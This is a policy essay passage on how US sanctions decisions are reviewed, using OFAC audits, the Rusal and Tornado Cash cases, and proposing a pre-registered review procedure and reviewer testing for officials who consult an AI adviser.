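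OFAC thoroughly checks whether a particular person qualifies for the sanctions list. *TFI's Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions Program Complied With Requirements* (2024), an audit by the Treasury Department's inspector general, describes the process. The evidence must give "reason to believe" that the target meets the legal criteria. OFAC's managers and lawyers review it, and usually the Justice and State departments do too. Officials also rate the likely impact of a listing as low, moderate or high, and discuss unintended consequences with the National Security Council's staff. Of the 81 decisions the inspector general examined, 25 ended without a listing.

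Of the case files for the 44 decisions that led to a listing, 14 lacked the signed memo that blocks the target's property, and three lacked evidence of legal review. OFAC told the auditors that officials short of time may have approved some cases verbally or by email. The auditors found no evidence that anyone had listed a target without approval, so the failure was in record-keeping.

The failure would be more serious if an AI adviser had helped with the case, because auditors would need the question, the model's version, its answer and any changes the official made. Without those, they couldn't tell whether reviewers ever disagreed with the adviser. The audit covered decisions from 2017 and 2018 but came out in March 2024, partly because of the pandemic. That is far too late to correct a tool in daily use.

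Humanitarian exemptions work much earlier than human review. In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes, so food aid stays legal under those freezes even if an AI adviser fails to account for it. But an exemption doesn't require banks to process the payment, and many would rather refuse a small transfer than risk a large fine.

Licences can repair harm after a sanction starts. On April 6, 2018, OFAC listed seven Russian oligarchs and 12 of their companies, including the aluminium producer Rusal, and world aluminium prices jumped. Over the next two months, OFAC issued and amended five general licences, which allow a whole class of transactions. It took Rusal off the list in January 2019. This correction was fairly quick because metal prices react within hours and large companies complain. Patients who can't get a drug have less influence, and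 OFAC generally has no obligation to grant a licence.

Expiry dates force officials to decide whether to continue a sanction, but don't require them to find out whether it has worked. A US national emergency, the legal basis for most sanctions programmes, lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

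Courts review whether the government had the legal power and enough evidence to impose a sanction, not whether the sanction was wise. OFAC sanctioned the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash in August 2022. In November 2024, 27 months later, a US appeals court ruled that OFAC had acted illegally in blocking part of the service, because software that nobody can own or change was not property that OFAC could block.

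### A review procedure

A better procedure would start before anyone consults the AI adviser. Suppose officials are considering banning fish imports from a neighbouring country that has detained a fishing crew. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. Officials write down the goal and a stopping rule. They want the crew released by June 30. They will lift the ban within a week of the release, and drop it after nine months without progress unless the minister gives a new reason in writing.
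2. Each reviewer privately records the chance of a release with and without the ban. The average is 40% with it and 30% without.
3. The adviser compares several options, including quiet negotiation, a narrower ban and doing nothing. It gives the full ban a 65% chance of success and doing nothing 30%.
4. The developer lists the past cases behind the 65%, whether they include threats, and what stands in for the missing counterfactual. There are six similar cases, and in four of them the sender had also threatened force.
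5. A separate team estimates the harm to fishing families and to consumers at home. It doesn't see the adviser's estimate and has no role in promoting the ban.
6. Officials set a date, three months away, to compare what has happened with what everyone predicted.

The adviser expects the ban to add 35 percentage points to the chance of a release, while the reviewers expect it to add 10. The reviewers can investigate that gap, much of which may come from the four cases involving force. They might not have written down 40% if they had seen the adviser's 65% first. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation.

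The developer should supply the list of past cases because a language model asked about its own training may invent an answer. The review also needs a statistician, who could use an accurate list to notice a selection effect, although the list won't correct it.

The procedure still depends on reviewers who pay attention, and managers can test whether they do. They could mix in memos with planted errors, such as a missing cost or a false claim about a bank, and tell reviewers the same day what they missed. Airports test screeners in a similar way by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans. Such tests would give officials the quick feedback that real sanctions don't, at least on visible errors. Managers would have to remove the planted memos before anyone acted on them.

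Some errors appear only across many decisions, and catching them requires a different reviewer. An auditor outside the sanctions office could go through the saved recommendations once or twice a year, looking for unexplained differences between countries and for harms that the adviser regularly underestimates.

### What the procedure would cost

The extra staff time would be manageable. Ten more hours of review for each of the 1,764 names that OFAC listed in 2025 would take 17,640 hours, or about ten people working full-time for a year. Most names also arrive in batches with a common purpose, so officials could set the goal and compare the alternatives once per batch.

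Delay is a bigger problem. If the owner of a bank account learns that a freeze is coming, the money may be gone before officials finish their discussion. For urgent freezes, officials could write down the goal, record their own forecasts and check the law on the first day, then complete the review within a month. A ban on fish can usually wait for the full review. Officials could start treating every case as urgent, so somebody outside the office should count how often they use the shortened process and how often they complete the rest on time.

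The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automated systems. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) suggests that its effect on automation bias may depend on the task. The effect of time pressure on paperwork is clearer, given the explanation OFAC offered the auditors.

There is also a good argument against making the procedure so burdensome that officials give up on AI. GAO's and Friedman's findings suggest that officials' present practice is not a high standard. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the AI led doctors to change answers from wrong to right nearly five times as often as from right to wrong. *AI Consilium* describes two trials in which doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone, so human approval doesn't necessarily improve a recommendation.

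The medical comparison is weaker for sanctions, because those researchers knew the right diagnoses and could count how many answers were corrected and how many were made worse. Nobody knows the right answers for embargoes in the same way. The argument is most convincing for tasks that officials can check themselves. An AI system could search every draft for a missing goal, list the alternatives that nobody mentioned and write the best case against the recommendation. A false alarm would take an official a few minutes to dismiss.

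Officials who use AI for the recommendation itself also risk all making the same mistake. When ten officials misjudge a target in different ways, their errors partly cancel out, but if all ten consult the same AI system, they may make the same error and take their agreement as confirmation. Recording their own forecasts before consulting it would at least preserve their disagreement.
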